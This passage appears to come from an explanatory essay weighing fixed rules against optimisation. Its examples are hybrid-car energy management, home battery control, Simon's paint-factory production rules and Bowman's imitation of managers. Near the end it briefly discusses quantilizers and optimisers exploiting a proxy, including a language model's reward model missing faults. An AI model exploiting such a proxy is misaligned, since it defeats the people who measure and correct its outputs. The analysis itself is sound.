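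Optimisation improves fuel economy by about 6 per cent over rules, according to a review by Wang, Hong and Zhao (2025), *Research and Comparative Analysis of Energy Management Strategies for Hybrid Electric Vehicles*. The review also reports that strategies that learn from data reduce fuel use by about 5 to 17 per cent.

Individual results vary much more. In *Deep Neural Network NMPC for Computationally Tractable Optimal Power Management* (2024), a controller that used traffic predictions burned 4.76 per cent less fuel than a rule-based one and finished with the same battery charge. *Traffic-aware Hierarchical Integrated Thermal and Energy Management for Connected HEVs* (2026) reports fuel savings of up to 26.3 and 40.2 per cent on two standard driving cycles. That controller managed heat as well as power, which gave it more ways to save fuel. It also used the battery more, so the fuel figures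 overstate the benefit if the battery finished with less charge. The cabin temperature fluctuated for up to 13 minutes at the start, a drawback for passengers that the fuel figures don't measure.

*Dynamic programming* finds the theoretically best sequence of choices by breaking a trip into small steps and working backwards from the end. It requires the whole trip to be known in advance, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities tracked. If each quantity can take 100 values, two quantities give 10,000 combinations and four give 100 million. Engineers therefore use it mainly to judge and improve other methods.

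Most of these comparisons probably overstate how well the optimisers perform. Gómez-Barroso and colleagues point out that many advanced strategies have been tested only in simulation and often depend on knowing the driving cycle in advance. Real fuel consumption is much higher than simulations and official tests suggest. In *Optimization of rule-based energy management strategies for hybrid vehicles using dynamic programming*, Zhu, Pritchard and colleagues (2022) add that the usual vehicle models miss behaviour that a car's own sensors detect. They ran their optimisation on data from vehicle tests and used the results to look for improvements to the rules.

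### When the forecast is wrong

How much of an optimiser's advantage survives in real traffic depends on its forecasts and on what a wrong forecast costs. Let G be its gain over a fixed rule when the forecast is right, and L its loss relative to the rule when the forecast is wrong. The optimiser does better on average if

chance that the forecast is right > L/(G + L)

Suppose a plug-in hybrid has enough charge for 10 kilometres, and its driver plans 10 kilometres of motorway followed by 10 of city streets. Electric driving saves 0.05 litres of fuel per kilometre on the motorway and 0.08 in the city. A rule that uses the battery first saves 0.5 litres. A controller that relies on the plan keeps the charge for the city and saves 0.8 litres, but it saves nothing if the driver recharges before reaching the city. The gain from a correct forecast (G) is 0.3 litres and the loss from a wrong one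 (L) is 0.5, so the forecast has to be right at least 62.5 per cent of the time for the controller to save as much as the rule on average.

Rules can give up less performance in buildings. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) describes typical rules for a house. The heat pump keeps the temperature the occupants choose, and the battery stores surplus solar power and releases it when the panels produce too little. The thesis calls such rules easy to understand but sometimes limited in performance. A predictive controller could instead heat the house or charge the battery while electricity is cheap.

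Suppose the battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at night and 30 in the evening, and surplus solar power sells for 5. When the forecast is cloudy, the predictive controller fills the battery overnight for $1.

| Weather after a cloudy forecast | Saving with the rule | Saving with the predictive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | $0 | $2.00 |
| Sunny | $3.00 | $2.50 |

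A correct forecast of cloud gains $2 and a wrong one loses 50 cents, so these forecasts need to be right only 20 per cent of the time to break even. This controller, unlike the car, can rely on a fairly poor forecast.

Heating has the same proxy problem, because a controller that minimised only the energy bill would let the house go cold. Designers can prevent this by requiring a minimum temperature, which works because temperature is easy to measure. The controller then saves money only within limits that the occupants find comfortable.

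### Simon's paint factory

Simon did some of his best-known practical work on optimisation. With Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, he studied how a paint factory should set its production and workforce each month as sales rose and fell. Steady production leaves the factory with too much stock in some months and too little in others, but matching production closely to sales means paying for overtime, hiring and layoffs.

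The four described their method in *Planning Production, Inventories, and Work Force* (1960). They approximated each cost with a quadratic curve, so that a deviation twice as large costs four times as much. From these curves they derived formulas that turn the current workforce, current stock and a sales forecast into decisions for the coming month. When they applied the formulas to the factory's past sales, the estimated costs were lower than those of the managers' actual decisions.

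These formulas were optimal only for the simplified factory that the curves described, so Simon could later count such work as a form of satisficing. They were also fixed rules that a clerk could apply every month without any further search once the mathematicians had derived them. Comparing "rules" with "optimisation" can therefore be misleading, since a designer can optimise once to produce a rule that the factory then follows.

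In 1963 the management researcher Edward Bowman fitted formulas to managers' past decisions, so that the formulas reproduced what the managers did on average. He found that following such a formula consistently could work as well as a mathematically derived rule, or better.

Quadratic costs help to explain how this can happen. If a decision misses the best value by a varying amount, then

average loss = (average error)² + variance of the error

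Suppose managers produce 3 units too many on average, but their decisions vary from month to month with a standard deviation of 10. Their average loss, measured as squared error, is 3² + 10², or 109. A rule that copies only their average behaviour removes the variation, so its loss is 9. A derived rule has no loss if its designers estimated the costs perfectly. If their estimates make it miss by 5 units every month, its loss is 25, and the rule that copies the managers' average behaviour is better.

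In this example the managers' judgement is sound, and their inconsistency causes most of the damage. Bowman's approach resembles imitating human demonstrations, which was hard to beat in Carey's games too. Like imitation, it repeats any mistake the managers make regularly and may fit badly when conditions change.

The formula also shows a drawback of choosing randomly among acceptable options, as quantilizers do. If losses grow with the square of the distance from the best decision, random variation adds to losses even when the choices are right on average. Randomness suits problems in which a rare exploit does most of the harm, but a steady rule is better for something like monthly paint production.

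### Comparing the loss with the harm avoided

Leaving computation aside, a restraint is worth its cost if

chance that the proxy fails × harm avoided > chance that it holds × value lost

The static rules in the marketplace gave up at most about 3 per cent of a day's reward. If an optimiser's mistake would wipe out a full day's reward, the rules are worth using when such mistakes happen more than about once in 34 days. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule gave up between 10 and 44 per cent on average, so it would be worth using only if mistakes that wiped out a full run's reward happened at least once in every 3 to 11 runs.

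The computation a rule saves can outweigh the performance it gives up, but mainly where delay is harmful. The solver's 13 minutes of planning were disastrous for a website under heavy traffic, but would hardly matter to a factory that plans once a month.

People can easily overestimate the value lost, because they often measure it with the same proxy that the optimiser maximises. In the earlier example of the rescue robot, a fixed rule that always used the same configuration would seem to give up almost 9 units, although all the configurations were equally good. Engineers can measure the true loss for a car by driving it and measuring the fuel it uses. For a language model, developers would need people to judge outputs from both the restrained and unrestrained versions, carefully enough to notice faults that the reward model misses.
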